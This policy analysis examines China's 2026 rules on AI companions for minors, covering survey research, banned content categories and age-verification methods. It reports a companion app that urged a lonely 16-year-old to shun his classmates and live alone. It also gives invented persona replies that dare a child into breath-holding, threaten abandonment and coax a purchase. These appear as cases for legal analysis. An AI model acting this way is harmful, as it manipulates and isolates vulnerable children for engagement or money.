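Among those uses, 35.2% of pupils chose chatting with AI or telling it their private thoughts, fewer than the 46.4% who said they wanted to ask only AI about their troubles. If both figures are shares of AI users, at least one user in ten agreed with the statement about troubles but didn't report confiding in AI. So some of the 46.4% were probably expressing a preference, or a low opinion of the adults around them, rather than describing a habit.

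The survey's questions were about AI, which covers homework helpers as well as companion apps. None of the published items mentions a virtual partner or relative. The China Youth Daily reported that the share who preferred AI to real people was highest in primary school, at over 24%. Children that young may well become attached to a chatbot, but most of them are presumably not looking for romance.

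It is also uncertain whether the survey influenced the ban. Zou called it "recently released" on 27 April 2026, more than two weeks after the CAC published the final text. Officials may have seen the results earlier, but the survey was cited in the press to justify the ban mainly after they had decided on it.

### Unhappy children and heavy users

Sun's team did find strong associations between a preference for AI and unhappiness. These are the gaps in the share who would rather chat with AI than with real people:

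| Groups compared | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Very high and very low psychological stress | 29.6 |
| Very bad and very good relationship with parents | 25.1 |
| Very heavy and very light schoolwork | 22.2 |

The China Youth Daily reported a similar gap between pupils who got on badly with their teachers and those who got on well with them. In the first group, 51.2% preferred AI to real people, nearly 30 percentage points more than in the second.

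These differences are large, but they would look smaller if the comparison were between ordinary pupils rather than the two ends of a scale. Sun treats stress, workload and family relations as influences on how children use AI, whereas the case for a ban depends on AI use harming children. The survey questioned each child once, so it can't establish either direction. A lonely child may turn to AI, a child absorbed in AI may become lonely, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both.

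Sun also found that 36.6% of children whose parents firmly opposed AI said they wanted to rely on it instead of thinking for themselves, compared with 19.5% of those whose parents supported its use. Parents may well forbid AI because they have noticed that a child relies on it too much, so the difference does not prove that prohibition backfires. The same caution applies to the figures on stress and loneliness, whichever policy they seem to favour.

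Surveys that follow the same children over time can better show whether AI dependence leads to mental health problems or the reverse. In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. By their measure, about 17% were dependent on AI at first and about 24% later. Mental health problems at the first survey predicted AI dependence at the second, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Using AI to escape or to find company explained much of the link. These results are some evidence against the idea that AI makes healthy children ill. AI could still harm children who are already struggling if it takes the place of help they would otherwise have looked for. The study also measured dependence on AI of any kind, and models have since become much better at providing company.

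An experiment by Kim and colleagues, *"I Am Here for You"* (2025), also suggests that vulnerable children are more drawn to chatbots that act like friends. They showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem. One version sounded like a devoted friend; the other was informative and made clear that the chatbot was not human. The adolescents more often preferred the friendly version, and those who did had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the others. The experiment shows how a human-like manner affects a chatbot's appeal to young people, but because they only read transcripts, it doesn't show how months of such conversations would affect them.

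### Use and dependence

The Pew Research Center polled 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 64% had used a chatbot and more than one in four did so daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. In China, people aged 19 and under made up 26.4% of the 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, the People's Daily reported from official statistics, which comes to roughly 159 million. These figures show how many young people a harm could reach, but they don't measure dependence.

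Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, tried to measure dependence more directly in a 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 86% used AI, and that 20% of users and 42% of daily users said they would find it hard to stay away from it. In the organisation's own account, *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, Zimmermann calls such answers signs of dependency.

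"Signs" is a fair word as long as it isn't taken as proof of addiction. A pupil who uses AI for every essay would find it hard to do without, just as most people would find it hard to do without a search engine. Clinicians usually look for more before they speak of addiction, such as failed attempts to cut down and damage to sleep, school or friendships. The question also covers all kinds of AI, as Sun's survey does, so the answers don't distinguish children who would miss the homework help from those who would miss a companion.

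Reports from clinics and families describe the more serious cases. Xu Gaoyang, a psychotherapist at Beijing Anding Hospital, a psychiatric hospital, told the People's Daily that the number of young patients who rely too heavily on AI chat had clearly risen in recent years, but gave no figures. One 15-year-old girl kept mentioning a friend who was vitally important to her, and her doctor had to ask several times before learning that the friend was an AI. Some increase would be expected anyway, since AI use among all teenagers rose sharply in the same years. Psychiatric patients are also not representative of teenagers in general.

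*为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”* (China Youth Daily, 2026) describes a 16-year-old in Sichuan, whom it calls Li Yihang, who talked to an AI for more than three hours a day and sometimes until three in the morning. The app told him that his classmates didn't understand him and that he need only talk to it. When he asked how to live apart from society, it suggested camping alone in the mountains. Li already had few friends and often slept badly, so his case can't show whether the AI made him withdrawn. But the messages are evidence of a fault in the product, because it is wrong for a companion app to tell a lonely boy not to bother with his classmates, whatever its average effect on users.

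### Studies of adults

Some of the stronger research designs have so far been used only on adults, and their results are mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot by text or voice, on personal or impersonal topics, for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation despite the random assignment, and lonelier people may have talked to the chatbot more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

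*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The effect appeared again over a week of daily use, but a week is too short to show long-term effects. People could feel less lonely each evening and still become more isolated over a year.

Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) mentions, in one sentence, a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, in which companions eased loneliness but long-term use was associated with more anxiety and depression. This seems to be *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, by Yuan and colleagues, some of them at Aalto University in Finland. If so, the researchers studied Reddit posts. They compared people's language before and after they began to write about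 AI companions with the language of similar users who had not, and found more expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The comparison group makes this better evidence than a single survey. But Reddit posts are not diagnoses, and people may start using a companion just as their lives are getting worse, which matching users on their earlier posts can't fully rule out.

Findings from adults can't be applied directly to a 13-year-old. Adolescents have less experience of relationships to compare an AI with, which is a reason to expect larger harms. But school, parents and classmates also take up much of their day, while many isolated adults have nothing similar. The adult studies make both relief and dependence plausible in minors, but they don't show how large either effect would be.

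### What children get out of it

Children who confide in AI often give sensible reasons. Li Yihang said AI let him talk without interrupting or judging him, while his parents were busy with work every day and gave perfunctory answers. A secondary school pupil in Henan, whose parents work in Beijing, told the China Youth Daily that she turned to AI after a quarrel in which everyone around her thought she was to blame. She said it took her side unconditionally, which is comforting but also a problem.

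Teachers who have watched children use AI companions tend to see some value in them. Qin Ling, who heads research at a girls' school in Shanghai, visited more than 20 rural teaching sites to see how AI companion devices worked for children whose parents had left to work in the cities. Talking to AI can ease a child's anxiety to some extent, Qin told the People's Daily, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem. The head of one site in Qinghai, who sees the children every day, wanted the AI improved and asked Qin whether it could learn to say something other than nice things.

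Some children who ask an AI for advice might otherwise ask nobody. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports an American survey in which many young people turned to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, some of them sexual. This does not show that the guidance was good. There is some evidence of serious benefit among young adults. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide (Maples et al., 2024). But the students had chosen to keep using the app, so the sample probably missed people whom it had harmed or disappointed.

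A ban on virtual partners and relatives need not remove these benefits, since a 15-year-old may still confide in an AI that plays neither role. The loss depends on whether the role itself provides some of the benefit. A child whose mother works far away might get something from an AI aunt that a study assistant can't provide, or might only miss the mother more. Nobody seems to have studied this.

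### Romance and pretend families

Very little research separates the relationships China has banned from other AI use, and most of what exists on minors measures how common these relationships are. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly, but fewer than one in ten used one for romance or flirting. Most users still spent more time with real friends. That year, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, reported that 19% of high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Many students could be reporting the same relationship, so the figure is a poor measure of how many teenagers have one.

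*Counterfeit Connections* (Willoughby and colleagues, 2025) did examine romantic use separately, but among adults. Of nearly 3,000 Americans, about one in five had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, and those who had were more likely to report symptoms of depression. Because it was a single survey, it is hard to tell cause from effect, as in Sun's study.

The Chinese press has described at least one child with an AI boyfriend, and her story does not fully support either side's argument. The girl, in the sixth year of primary school, told the China Youth Daily that she asked her virtual boyfriend about menstruation, sexual assault and violence at school, which she would never raise with her parents. One day she covered her camera and asked him to guess what she was wearing. He described her pink coat, her loose hair and the bed she was sitting on, then admitted to being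 a human employee. She was frightened and deleted her account. If her story is accurate, the romance let her ask questions that adults had left unanswered, and the danger came from a stranger rather than from dependence on a machine.

There is even less evidence that virtual relatives harm minors. None of the surveys and experiments above compares an AI parent or sibling with an AI friend, in children or adults, so they provide no evidence for forbidding a 16-year-old an AI brother while allowing an AI best friend. The research does give some support to the view that children who are already unhappy are drawn to human-like AI, and that heavy use can be bad for them.

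Better evidence would be hard to get. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers randomly assign AI boyfriends to 13-year-olds, and a survey of Chinese teenagers now would ask about a service that companies are not allowed to offer them. Researchers could still follow teenagers who had such a persona before July 2026 and compare those who lost it with those who kept it on apps that failed to detect their age. The two groups would differ in other ways, since a teenager who gets around an age check probably wants the persona more, but the study would at least be about the relationships that the ban covers.

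## What content may these services not generate for minors?

Article 8(4) of the Measures forbids providers to generate content for minors that may cause extreme emotions, induce bad habits or lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour. This also applies to personas that the ban on virtual partners and relatives permits, such as a study companion that dares a child to do something dangerous. China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) presents the three types of content as a complete list, but in City-Yuwa's translation they are examples of a wider prohibition on content that may affect minors' physical or mental health.

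Because the clause says "may", a regulator only has to show that the content could have led a child to copy a stunt or come to harm, not that it did. Taken literally, this would cover a great deal, since an honest account of a war may distress some children. The words "unsafe", "extreme" and "bad" narrow the clause somewhat. A sensible regulator would probably ask how an ordinary child of the user's age is likely to react, but the Measures do not include such a test.

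The December 2025 draft had no such clause. Its list of barred content included threats to national security, obscenity, gambling, violence and insults, according to *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. Those prohibitions protected users of all ages.

### Where the wording comes from

The phrases in Article 8(4) appeared in earlier Chinese internet rules. Since March 2020, rules on online content have required producers to guard against material that might lead minors to imitate unsafe or antisocial acts or pick up bad habits. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms barred companies from pushing such material to minors. Article 23 of the 2024 Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace added "extreme emotions". The Cybersecurity Association of China (2025) reprints all three texts in an annex to its voluntary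 standard on generative AI for minors, *向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引*. Article 8(4) omits antisocial acts, but this probably matters little because its list is open-ended.

Article 23 also required the CAC and other ministries to define the kinds of content in more detail. They did so in separate rules that classify potentially harmful online content ("the classification rules"), in force since 1 March 2026. Eight bodies, including the education and public security authorities, issued these rules, according to *China's cyberspace regulators announce measures for protection of minors* (Li, 2026). The June 2025 draft listed more than 30 types of content, China Daily (2025) reported.

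The timing of the classification rules may explain why Article 8(4) appeared only in the final text of the Measures. The eight bodies adopted the rules on 26 December 2025 and issued them on 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification measures for online information…*. The CAC released its draft on AI companions on 27 December, before the rules were public. By April, the CAC could use their wording.

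The classification rules have four categories. The examples in the table come from Digital Policy Alert and a 2026 expert commentary published by CCTV News, *以精细化信息分类管理筑牢未成年人网络保护屏障*. The last column gives invented cases of a persona producing such content.

| Category | Examples in the rules | What a persona might do |
|---|---|---|
| Content that may lead minors to imitate or engage in bad conduct | Sexual innuendo, online abuse, dangerous acts, misuse of medicines, cheating at school, extreme fan behaviour, irrational spending | Suggest skipping meals to lose weight |
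| Content that may harm minors' values | Flaunting wealth, distorted ideas of beauty, pseudoscience, the claim that studying is useless | Tell a pupil that exams are for fools |
| Improper use of minors' images | Staged videos of children, using children for profit or to stir up controversy | Turn a child's photo into a mocking video |
| Improper disclosure or use of minors' personal information | Using information without consent, getting children to reveal it themselves | Coax a child into giving a home address |

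Article 8(4) does not refer to these categories, so they guide its interpretation without settling it. State media have read the two sets of rules together, as in Jin Yu's People's Daily commentary on the ban, which cites the classification rules and uses sexual innuendo as its example. That category matters for companion apps because a flirtatious line can be unsuitable for a child even when it is far from pornographic.

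### Banned content and content that needs a warning

Chinese law separates content that is illegal for everyone from content that is legal but may affect minors. Article 22 of the 2024 Regulations puts pornography, violence, gambling and incitement to suicide or self-harm in the illegal group. Nobody may produce or publish such material, even with a warning label.

The classification rules cover only the legal group. Anyone who publishes such content must put a prominent warning in front of it, according to Chen's *The CAC Introduces New Online Safety Rules For The Protection Of Minors*. Platforms must keep it out of pop-ups, the first screen of a homepage and other conspicuous places. It may not appear at all in products made specifically for minors. The CCTV commentary defends this approach as better than deletion because adults keep their access while children and parents get a warning.

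Warnings suit videos better than conversations, because a platform can review and label a finished video, while a companion app writes each reply in real time. The Cybersecurity Association's standard, in force since 1 December 2025, nonetheless applied the warning system to generative AI. It allowed an AI service to produce content that might cause extreme emotions or bad habits in minors if the service displayed a prominent notice first. The standard's drafters included Alibaba, MiniMax and the company behind Douyin.

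The classification rules are stricter for AI services, which must have safeguards to avoid showing such content to minors. Article 8(4) goes further and forbids providers from generating it for them. A persona's boast about drinking all night may therefore be unlawful if generated for a 13-year-old, even with a warning above it, though the same boast may be lawful for a 30-year-old.

### The rules that protect users of all ages

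Three other clauses of Article 8 also protect minors, but they apply to adults as well. Han Kun's briefing calls them red lines for life and health, emotional dependence, and the manipulation of decisions. They differ from Article 8(4) in how they refer to harm:

| Clause | What providers may not do | Harm mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 8(2), all users | Generate content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm, or that is verbally abusive | Damage to health or dignity |
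| 8(4), minors only | Generate content that may lead to unsafe acts, extreme emotions or bad habits | A possible effect on health is enough |
| 8(5), all users | Cater to users excessively and induce dependence or addiction | Damage to real relationships |
| 8(6), all users | Use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions | Damage to lawful rights and interests |

In 8(2), the damage seems to describe the kind of content, so a regulator could presumably act against a persona that praises suicide before anyone is hurt. In 8(5) and 8(6), it reads more like a result that the regulator has to show, which could be difficult with a lonely teenager who may have had few friends to begin with.

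But 8(5) and 8(6) are broader in another way, because they cover more than generating content. A company could break them by how it designs a persona, which fits Chen Zihan's point that harmless messages can add up to manipulation.

In September 2026 the CAC published draft State Council provisions on minors' internet use, which the Yangcheng Evening News reproduced. Article 8 would forbid algorithms that induce emotional dependence, addiction or excessive spending in minors. Because the article does not mention damage to real relationships, it would make dependence easier to act on when the user is a minor. The comment period ended on 17 October.

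### When the user is already in distress

Article 13 requires providers to respond when a user is in trouble, whatever the cause. If a provider finds that a user is experiencing extreme emotions, it must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user clearly appears to be in a situation that threatens life or health, such as attempting suicide, the provider must intervene, for instance by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The provider must do the same if the user faces or has already suffered a major financial loss.

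A reply can break Article 13 without breaking Article 8(4), and vice versa. If a girl writes that she cannot bear another day and the persona changes the subject to music, the provider has failed to respond to her distress, but the persona has not generated anything dangerous. A persona that encourages a boy to climb onto a roof may break Article 8(4) even if he was never in distress.

The December draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide, but Article 13 of the final text requires only "necessary measures" and doesn't specify who must intervene. Providers must also protect privacy while they look for risks, even though noticing danger means closely monitoring some very private conversations. They then have to decide when to tell a parent. Contacting a parent could make matters worse for a child who is afraid of that parent, so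 the option of another emergency contact is useful.

### Four replies to a 13-year-old

Suppose a 13-year-old is talking to an AI friend, which the ban on virtual intimate relationships probably does not cover. The four replies below are invented, and the assessments are interpretations of the text.

An AI friend that tells a child, "Hold your breath until you see stars. I'll count," clearly breaches Article 8(4) because the child may well try it. It is a breach even if the child doesn't. The CAC named suffocation challenges among the dangerous acts it would target in a four-month campaign that began in July 2026, the Beijing News reported. A persona that explains why such challenges are dangerous should not breach the article. If the child replies that they have tried it and feel faint, Article 13 also applies.

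When the child mentions a classmate's party, the friend says, "If you go, I won't be here when you get back." This message is harder to fit under 8(5), because a threat is not excessive catering. It looks like psychological manipulation under 8(6), but a missed party is a weak example of damage to someone's lawful rights. Article 8(4) is the better basis, since the threat may cause panic in a child who is attached to the persona. If the friend makes the threat because the child is trying to log off, the provider may also breach Article 19, which forbids providers from obstructing a user's exit by prolonging the interaction.

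A week later, the friend asks for a present, saying, "Everyone else's friend has a necklace. It's only 30 yuan, and then I'll know you care." The classification rules list irrational spending, so the line may induce a bad habit under 8(4). It may also be manipulation under 8(6), since the child at least loses money, though 30 yuan is not a major loss that would oblige the company to call a parent. Article 24 of the 2024 Regulations may be the simplest basis for action, because it bans commercial marketing to minors through automated decision-making. A sales pitch that the app times and words using its notes on the child would probably count, but an ordinary price list would not.

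The last reply is a story about a dog that waits at a station every evening for an owner who has died. The child cries. The story should be lawful because ordinary sadness, which is common in children's books, is not extreme, although "may cause extreme emotions" could cover it if read literally. That would be less certain if the child had just said that their father had died, because the story might then cause much greater distress. A story that presented the owner's suicide as beautiful would fall under 8(2).

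A cautious company might still block sad stories for all minors, because it risks a penalty for allowing prohibited content, while Article 8 contains no penalty for blocking more than it requires. Personas could then avoid the subject of grief even when a child wants to talk about it.

### The missing thresholds

Zhang Linghan told the Southern Metropolis Daily that the lack of measurable standards for addiction and distress leaves platforms in a dilemma over risk control. This objection applies mainly to Article 8(5) and Article 13. The only numerical standard in the Measures related to overuse is the two-hour usage reminder in Article 18.

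Suppose an app has 100,000 underage users, 100 of whom are in acute danger in a given week, and its detector catches 90% of those 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the other users. It would identify 90 children in danger and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the company contacted a parent every time, more than nine in ten calls would be about a child who was not in danger. A less sensitive detector would alarm fewer families needlessly but miss more children who needed help. The Measures do not specify which error providers should try harder to avoid.

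A fixed number would not work in every case, because one child may be in danger after a single message while another may chat for three hours a day and be fine. Regulators could still set a minimum detection rate or publish test conversations that a system must handle correctly.

For Article 8(4), examples are probably more useful than numbers, because the question is what a message may lead a child to do. *《未成年人互联网不健康内容分类与代码》国家标准解读* (Fu and Long, 2023) describes a national standard that sorts unhealthy online content for minors into more than 100 items on three levels. A reviewer can use such a list to identify smoking or gambling as a topic, but not to judge whether a particular story is too sad for a particular child.

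The CAC does not appear to have set a threshold in response to Zhang. Its September draft for the State Council would repeat the duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a minor's life is at risk, again without defining when a life counts as at risk. 董 and 汪, the legal scholars who want tighter definitions, propose a risk assessment in advance, which would at least make companies decide how to handle such cases before they occur.

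The closest thing to a reply came from outside the CAC. *《未成年人网络生态防控与处置清单1.0》发布 让“网络黑话”无处遁形* (彭, 2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 a child-protection programme run by prosecutors in Beijing's Haidian district and a university research centre released industry guidelines on minors' use of AI. The guidelines set standards for AI conversations in eight areas, including age-appropriate language, emotional support and the boundaries of a relationship. They come with a scoring tool and examples of good and bad replies, and updates are planned.

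A scoring tool would partly address Zhang's complaint, because two companies could use it to judge the same reply in the same way. But these are industry guidelines, so a good score would not bind the CAC.

The programme also released a list that day of coded language used to reach children, which shows why updates matter. Prosecutors found that after companies added one two-letter codeword to their filters, abusers replaced it with numbers, symbols and eventually an emoji. Teenagers' slang also changes, so a detector that relies on last year's words for despair may miss a child who uses newer ones.

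## How are platforms expected to identify underage users?

A company can enforce the ban only if it knows, or has good reason to think, that a user is a minor. Han Kun's briefing therefore treats identifying minors as a preliminary step to both the ban and the consent rule for children under 14. The Measures require companies to identify minors but do not prescribe a method, so companies can choose anything from asking for a user's birthday to scanning their face. Every method misses some minors, and stricter methods generally require more personal data from adults.

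### What the Measures require

Article 12 requires users to give their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they register, but it does not require providers to check this information. The December 2025 draft required contacts only from minors and elderly users, so a company would have had to know who was a minor before it could ask for a guardian's number. The final text requires a contact from every user, so adults also have to give a relative's or friend's details.

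The third paragraph of Article 14 requires providers to take "effective measures" (City-Yuwa's translation) to identify minors while protecting users' privacy and personal information. Once they identify a minor, they must switch the service to minor mode or take other steps under national rules, and they must offer a way to appeal. The Measures do not list these other steps, so later rules could specify them.

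The draft would have made providers switch any "suspected" minor out of the adult version, but the final text drops the word "suspected". A company that thinks a user is probably 15 may therefore have time to ask for proof before switching them. This spares some adults from being switched by mistake, but it may also leave a real 15-year-old in the adult version while the company waits for an answer. A company might also avoid confirming users' ages so that it never has to switch them. The words "effective measures" limit that tactic, since a check that hardly ever identifies minors is hard to call effective.

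Regulators will also see some figures, because Article 23 requires a provider's security assessment to cover the age structure of its users, its protections for minors and its handling of appeals. A companion app that reported almost no minors would invite questions, because people aged 19 and under make up about a quarter of China's generative AI users.

### Asking the user or a parent

The simplest method is to ask users their age. At sign-up, they enter a date of birth, pick an age band or state whether they are under 18, and the app opens minor mode for anyone who gives a young enough age. This identifies children who are honest or do not realise that their answer will restrict their access, but it misses anyone who enters an earlier year of birth.

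In *从限制到调控* (2025), Liu Xiaochun, who teaches law at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that minor modes are so restrictive that many children pose as adults to avoid them. Platforms then know too little about their users' ages to protect the children among them. A ban on virtual partners presumably gives teenagers who want such a partner another reason to lie about their age.

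A parent can also identify a child as a minor by switching on minor mode in the app or on the phone. Liu says minor mode depends on a parent doing this in most cases. This approach works for a 9-year-old whose parents set up the phone, but it does little for a 15-year-old with a second account or a child whose parents have never heard of the setting.

### Phone numbers, ID numbers and face scans

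Most Chinese apps verify identity by phone number, which Liu calls weak verification. The user enters a code texted to the number, which links the account to a SIM card that a phone company has registered under someone's legal name. But the number alone is not enough to establish the user's age. Liu points out that parents often register a child's number in their own name, and a parent and child may share an account. Strong verification, by ID number, is compulsory in only a few fields, such as payments and online games.

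For the stronger check, the user enters a legal name and an 18-digit ID number, and the company checks whether the two match in official records. The number contains the holder's date of birth, so a match also gives the holder's age. This stops children who enter their own details or invent a number, but not those who copy the details from a parent's card, because the check doesn't verify who is entering them. Just Security notes that minors can get around the ID system this way.

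A face scan can catch many of these borrowed numbers. The user looks into the phone's camera, often blinking or turning their head to show that they are not holding up a photograph. Software then compares the face with the official photo linked to the ID number the user entered. A 13-year-old using her father's number would normally fail, but she would pass if her father did the scan for her, perhaps thinking the app was for homework.

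Liu reports that some game companies ask for a face scan after a model flags an account as probably belonging to a minor. The practice is not widespread, even in games, because people worry about leaks of facial data.

### The national online identity service

Since July 2025, a state-run service in China has let people prove their identity without giving an app their name or ID number. The Ministry of Public Security, the CAC and four other bodies issued its rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025). A person with a valid identity document applies to a central platform for a "network number", a string of letters and digits that does not show who they are, and a digital certificate that carries it.

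When an app has to verify a user, the user presents the certificate and the central platform checks it. If the app doesn't need to keep the identity details, the central platform may send the app only the result. It may also send an age marker to help the app meet its legal duties towards minors.

This would suit a companion app well, since the app only has to establish whether the user is under 14, between 14 and 17, or an adult. But the service is voluntary for both users and apps. An app that joins must give equal service to people who verify their identity another way, so a 15-year-old who does not want to be recognised can use that other method.

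Children under 14 can get a certificate only if a parent consents and applies on their behalf, so the age marker will tend to identify young children whose parents are already attentive.

### Inferring age from conversation

The methods above check an answer, a document or a face, usually once. Age inference relies on how the person uses the app. The signals might include complaints about a class teacher, or use that stops at eight on school mornings. Liu describes how age inference could work in AI services. The company would analyse an account's conversations and habits, score how closely they resemble a minor's, and apply protections to accounts with high scores. Users who object could prove their age with stronger evidence, such as a face scan or a photo of themselves holding their ID card.

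Platforms can infer a user's age from how they talk, which can identify a child who signed up with a parent's ID number. Companion apps are well placed to do this because users tell them so much. Liu expects AI services to identify minors more accurately than other apps can, without much extra cost. This is plausible, but Liu gives no measured error rates.

Role play could make it harder to infer users' ages from their chats on companion apps than Liu's argument suggests. A 35-year-old may play a pupil at a school for wizards, and a 14-year-old may play a married chief executive. Mentions of homework don't always come from children either, since teachers and parents also talk about it. A new user has said very little, so a child could spend some time with a virtual partner before the model had enough information to estimate their age.

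Training a model to recognise minors is also legally difficult. Article 16 of the Measures bars providers from training models on chat data that counts as sensitive personal information, unless the user has given separate consent or a statute or administrative regulation allows it. All personal information about children under 14 is sensitive, so the chats most useful for teaching a model to recognise a 12-year-old are among the hardest to use lawfully. According to Han Kun, companies have generally trained on chats unless the user opted out, and may have to change this. They could recruit consenting families or write artificial conversations, though a model trained on such data may be less accurate with real children.

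### What the industry standard recommends

The Cybersecurity Association of China lists several of these methods in its voluntary standard on generative AI for minors, T/CSAC 023-2025, published on 31 October 2025. Alongside Alibaba, MiniMax and the company behind Douyin, the drafters included Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the Beijing Internet Court and the Southern Metropolis Daily also took part. The standard suggests four ways to identify minors:

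| Method | How the standard describes it |
|---|---|
| Real-name verification | A phone number or ID number at registration, or identity documents when another service calls for them |
| Electronic identity system | The national system for minors in online games, for game services only |
| Active verification | A pop-up that asks for a birth date, an age band or whether the user is a minor |
| Other intelligent analysis | Automated identification, which companies are encouraged to improve while protecting minors' data |

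This part of the standard uses "should" (宜) throughout. It does not rank the methods, require companies to combine them or set an accuracy target, so on a literal reading a company can follow it by showing every new user a pop-up.

That would not make the pop-up an "effective measure" under Article 14. The standard came out before even the draft of the Measures, and an industry association cannot settle what a government rule means. The standard may still help a regulator, because companies that helped write this list can hardly argue that they knew of nothing better than a pop-up.

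### What Maoxiang commits to

Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, makes only weak public commitments. Just Security reported that the app "may" require age verification under its privacy policy, last updated on 15 July 2026. Minor mode is off by default. Users can trigger it by identifying themselves as underage; otherwise, they or a guardian must turn it on.

Maoxiang may do more to check ages than its privacy policy states. But Article 14 imposes a duty, and reserving the right to verify someone's age does not fulfil it. Self-identification is particularly weak here because a 14-year-old girl who wants an AI boyfriend, and knows that minors cannot have one, is very unlikely to volunteer her age.

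### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an app has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age inference finds 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| All users | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model correctly identifies 95% of adults, but the app has nine adults for every minor, so a third of the people flagged as minors are adults.

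As with a detector for distress, a stricter threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. If the company wrongly flagged only 1% of adults but found only 80% of minors, wrongly flagged adults would fall from 45,000 to 9,000, while undetected minors would double to 20,000.

An adult whom the company has wrongly moved to minor mode may have no way to reverse the change except an appeal. For example, a company might mistake a 30-year-old teacher for a minor because she often talks about her pupils, and she would lose a persona she has known for two years. Article 21 requires a convenient appeals channel with a clear procedure and a deadline for replies, but it lets the company choose the deadline and does not specify what proof is enough. The teacher would probably accept a day's wait, but she might not accept two months.

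Appeals also give children a second chance to avoid the restrictions. If a tenth of the 90,000 correctly flagged minors persuaded a parent to pass the check for them, 9,000 would return to the adult version, and the number of undetected minors would rise from 10,000 to 19,000. Requiring a face scan instead of a typed ID number would make this harder, but it would also place a greater burden on the 45,000 adults flagged by mistake.

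The company could limit the damage by acting in stages. When the model flags an account, the company could pause only the romantic and family personas and ask for proof of age, then switch the whole account to minor mode if none arrives. The final text seems to allow this, since it no longer requires a switch on suspicion alone.

### The privacy cost to adults

A company has to check its adult users to find the minors among them. If the app in the example asked everyone for an ID number, 900,000 adults would have to reveal their legal identity so the company could look for 100,000 children. If it inferred ages instead, it might ask only the flagged users for documents, but it would have to analyse the conversations of all 1,000,000 users.

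Identity checks are more sensitive on a companion app than on most others because the app may be able to link a user's name to an account of an affair or a breakdown. A leak of both could do serious harm. Inferring a user's age can work without a name, but it continues for as long as the person uses the app, and users may never learn how the model has classified them.

Article 13 already requires providers to look for signs of distress, so inferring age adds less monitoring than it would on a service that didn't already monitor conversations. The greater risk may be that companies use the results for other purposes, since a list of users who are probably 16 and lonely would be valuable to anyone selling to teenagers. Liu favours inference but wants the law to restrict such profiles to identifying and protecting minors, with assessments to catch misuse.

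The Measures require providers to protect privacy when identifying minors. Article 16 also requires safeguards such as encryption and access controls, and generally forbids providers from sharing chat data with third parties without clear consent. These rules do not define how much checking is excessive. A careful provider could record only the result, such as "adult" or "under 14", and delete the ID number or facial image after the check.

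The national identity service offers something similar, but it moves the identity check to a state platform, which could presumably see which apps a person verifies with. The service's rules forbid the platform to use the data for anything but identity checks without separate consent, unless a statute or administrative regulation provides otherwise. This arrangement may reassure adults who distrust companion apps, but probably not those who don't want the state to know about an AI girlfriend.

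### Needing consent before the age is known

Under Article 17, a provider needs a guardian's consent if a user is under 14, but finding out the user's age usually means processing personal information. The problem predates the Measures, because Article 31 of the Personal Information Protection Law and earlier rules on children's data already required this consent, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes.

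Liu sees a conflict between the duty to protect minors and the duty to get parental consent before processing children's data. A platform may fail to protect minors unless it analyses unidentified users to find the children among them, but it cannot get consent from those children's parents before doing so. Liu proposes an exception to the consent rule for processing that serves only to identify and protect minors.

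Providers may already have a partial exemption from the consent requirement. Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which the industry standard reprints in an annex, allows processing without the individual's consent where it is necessary to fulfil a legal duty, even if other provisions of the law require consent. A provider could argue that identifying minors is such a duty. But the exemption refers to the individual's consent, while Article 31 refers to a guardian's, and Article 17 of the Measures contains no exemption of its own. A cautious company would want a regulator to confirm the argument before relying on it.

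American regulators have dealt with a similar problem more openly. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission announced it would not enforce its children's privacy rule, known as COPPA, against operators that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age through age verification technology, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026). The rule itself has not changed, though the commission plans to review it.

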